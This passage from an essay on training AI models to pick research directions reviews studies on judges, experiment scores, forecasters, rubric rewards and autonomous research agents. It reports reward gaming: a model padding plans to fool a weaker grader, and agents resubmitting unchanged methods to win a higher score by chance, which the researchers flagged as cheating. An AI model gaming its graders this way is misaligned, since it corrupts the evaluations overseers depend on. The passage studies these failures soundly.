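| 100 | 9.9 | 20.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 12.4 | 49.7 | 4.8 |

With ten proposals, the formula's estimate is too high, because 95% of such batches contain no good direction. With 1,000, it is much too low for a perfect judge, since there are about five good directions to find. The weak judge gains little from the extra proposals and picks a good direction only about 8% of the time, because some of the nearly 1,000 ordinary proposals get very high scores by luck. Generating many proposals is therefore worth a lot when value is concentrated in a few directions, but only if the judge is much better than this one.

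### Learning from completed projects

Developers could avoid relying on judges by rewarding a model for the real results of its choices. The difficulty is the number of projects this would take. Suppose projects in one direction succeed 2% of the time and in another 1% of the time. The number of completed projects needed in each direction to tell them apart is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

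where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With 2% and 1%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 projects in each direction. At 103 hours per project, each direction would need about 120 years of full-time work.

Larger differences are easier to detect. Telling a 20% success rate from 10% takes about 200 projects in each direction, and telling 50% from 10% takes about 17. Reinforcement learning can also combine evidence from many similar directions, so it doesn't have to establish each difference separately. But at success rates of 1% or 2%, a batch of 100 projects contains one or two successes on average, so each update would depend mostly on luck.

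Researchers also make many choices within a project, such as which question to ask, which data to use and when to give up on a method. If the project succeeds, the basic reinforcement learning update makes all of these choices more likely, including the bad ones. Working out which choices earned the reward is the credit assignment problem. The same problem arises in Go, where one result rewards every move the winner made. Over millions of games, the bad moves that happened to occur in wins also occur in many losses, so their effects average out, but a few dozen research projects are too few for this to happen.

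Delay makes this worse. If results take three years, developers will probably have replaced the model that made the choices, and the field will have moved on, so the reward applies to a choice that nobody faces any longer. Developers therefore look for a substitute reward that arrives sooner.

### Running a small experiment

The most direct substitute for a late result is an early experimental one. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that produces such results for machine learning research. A language model reads the code for an existing training program and writes a description of a proposed change. Another program makes the change in a copy of the code, runs the experiment and returns a score on a standard test. Developers can use that score for best-of-n selection, for a search that repeatedly modifies the best ideas, or as a reward. To prevent cheating, the scoring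 code is in a separate file that the program running the experiment can't change.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose ideas for two problems in training language models. The average score of the model's ideas rose, but the score of its best ones did not, because the model settled on simple ideas that worked reliably.

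This is a serious weakness when most of the value is in rare directions. Suppose 1% of a model's ideas score 10 and the rest score 1, for an average of 1.09. A model that always proposes the same idea, scoring 2, has nearly twice the average but never produces a 10. Early results also miss ideas that work only at a larger scale or after several further steps, and they reflect only what the test measures.

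### Forecasting the result

Another substitute is a prediction of how the experiment would turn out. Besides testing human experts, Wen and colleagues gave a paper-search program to the version of GPT-4.1 they had trained on known results. On 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data, it picked the better idea 77% of the time. Without that training, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing, even with the paper search. On the 45 pairs the experts judged, the trained model was right 64.4% of the time.

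The two ideas in a pair came from the same paper, so often one was the paper's own method and the other an older method that it aimed to beat. A model could do well by learning to spot the newer one, but Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. Accuracy also held up when they added the names of famous laboratories to descriptions of the losing ideas. They then tested 289 other possible shortcuts, chosen from a language model's suggestions. For 34 of these, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong idea. The system somewhat favoured complex and specialised ideas.

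The most relevant test used unpublished ideas from the study by Si and colleagues. Wen and colleagues compared each idea with the method it was supposed to improve on. The system was right in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

Like other forecasters trained on test results, this one can't show whether the tests measure anything important, and a generator could learn to exploit its errors. Mule and colleagues say they haven't yet measured how much their own forecaster helps researchers shortlist ideas.

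### Grading the plan

A supervisor often judges a student's plan before the student runs any experiments. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, turned this kind of judgment into a training reward. For each of thousands of published papers, a language model extracted the research goal and a rubric of ten things that a good plan for that goal must include. A 30-billion-parameter model then wrote plans from the goals alone, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them using the rubrics. The reward was the share of rubric items the plan satisfied, with a penalty for plans over 750 words.

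Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours in total comparing plans the model wrote for 100 goals before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and in 31 of the 33 cases where all three experts judging a goal agreed. They thought these plans met the requirements better and would lead to better results, but were less clear and less feasible.

Goel and colleagues also compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the plans against the rubrics.

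| Source of the plans | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 12.0% |
| Plans that another model extracted from the papers | 24.1% |
| Model trained to imitate the extracted plans | 3.4% |
| Model trained with rubric rewards | 29.7% |

The imitator copied the style of the extracted plans, down to the first word, but began to miss requirements explicitly stated in the goal. The model trained with rewards scored higher than the plans the imitator had learned from. However, those plans were vague summaries that left out many important details, so outscoring them doesn't amount to beating the researchers who wrote the papers.

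The grader could also be gamed. After about 120 training steps, the 30-billion-parameter model's own grades kept rising, but those from Claude Sonnet 4 no longer rose with them. The later plans contained unnecessary details that may have fooled the weaker grader. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

Rubrics don't cover the choice of direction, so the person who sets the goal has to decide whether it is new and worth pursuing. The rubric also comes from a paper that already reached the goal, so a plan that would get there in an unexpected way may score too low. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' belief in better results is itself a forecast.

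### Training where checking is quick

Instead of rewarding slow research, developers can also train models in fields where checking is quick, such as mathematics with a proof checker or programming with tests. The reward is then close to the real aim, and a model can make thousands of attempts. But these checks only measure whether an answer is correct, so a model trained this way may become good at settling conjectures without learning which ones matter.

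Its skill would also have to carry over to fields without such checks, and the evidence for this is indirect. When Goel and colleagues trained a model only on medical research goals, it scored 15% higher on machine-learning goals than the untrained model did. But in both fields, language models did the grading, using rubrics.

### Ideas that people carried out

Si and colleagues tested whether proposals that look good lead to good research. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written either by an expert or by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without saying which. The researchers could adjust details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

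| Quality | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every quality as proposals, but lower on every quality as finished projects. With 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, although the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is statistically clear.

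Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of finished projects could see whether it had, and they noticed missing comparisons, poor measures and high costs that the proposal reviewers had mostly overlooked. Some of the AI ideas were impractical. One relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and six called for human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the result.

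A model rewarded according to experts' opinions of its proposals would therefore have learned to produce more ideas like these. The study used a model from 2024 and covered only new ways of prompting language models, so it provides little evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. Its evidence about human judges is less likely to be outdated.

### Two open-ended projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on whole research projects. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate funds for experiments. The original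 authors reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well, fixing faulty servers and running hundreds of experiments without help. The researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. This is roughly what imitation should produce, since many experts would have proposed the same things. The agents did badly at deciding what to do when those ideas ran into trouble.

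One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests. It had 110 hours left, but it never changed course again and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

The agents got frequent feedback from an AI reviewer that never accepted a draft. It raised many of the same objections as the human authors but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply a reward for reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether theirs is reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

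Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Repeating the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced mostly the same problems. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

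### Ten problems with a quick score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which studied ten ways language models misbehave, such as deceiving users, agreeing with users' mistakes or making up facts. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small model. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five standard tests. The agents could read about each other's results. Together they produced roughly 150 scored methods per problem.

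The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The best method for each also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. A separate check ruled out methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

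Starting agents from a human idea instead of letting them choose their own direction made no clear difference. When results come back within an hour, a poor starting point does little harm because the agent can abandon it. The agents also didn't need unusual ideas. On the problem of models agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach already dominant in the literature. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel. One of the resulting methods did much better than the ordinary one in simulated conversations, and the other did worse.

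The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

The three studies differ most in how quickly anyone learned whether a direction was good.

| Study | Feedback on the direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | One set of reviews, after about 100 hours of work | AI ideas averaged 3.41 out of 10, human ideas 3.97 |
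| Kirgis and colleagues | AI reviews during the project, and the authors' verdict after six days | Authors rejected both papers |
| Chen and colleagues | A test score after about 30 minutes of training, roughly 150 times per problem | Agents reduced all ten problems |

The last two studies used the same model, so its general ability can't explain the difference between their results. Speed alone doesn't explain it either, since the agents in the open-ended projects could also run experiments within hours. But those agents had no trustworthy score for judging whether an experiment had brought them closer to answering the question. In the other study, people had already decided which problems mattered and how to measure them, which is a large part of choosing a research direction.

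Chen and colleagues warn that progress may be slower on harder problems, because some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took a week instead of half an hour, five agents would need about seven months to try 150 methods. They suggest looking for quick measurements that reliably predict the slow ones, and training models to forecast which methods will work so that researchers can run the most promising experiments first.
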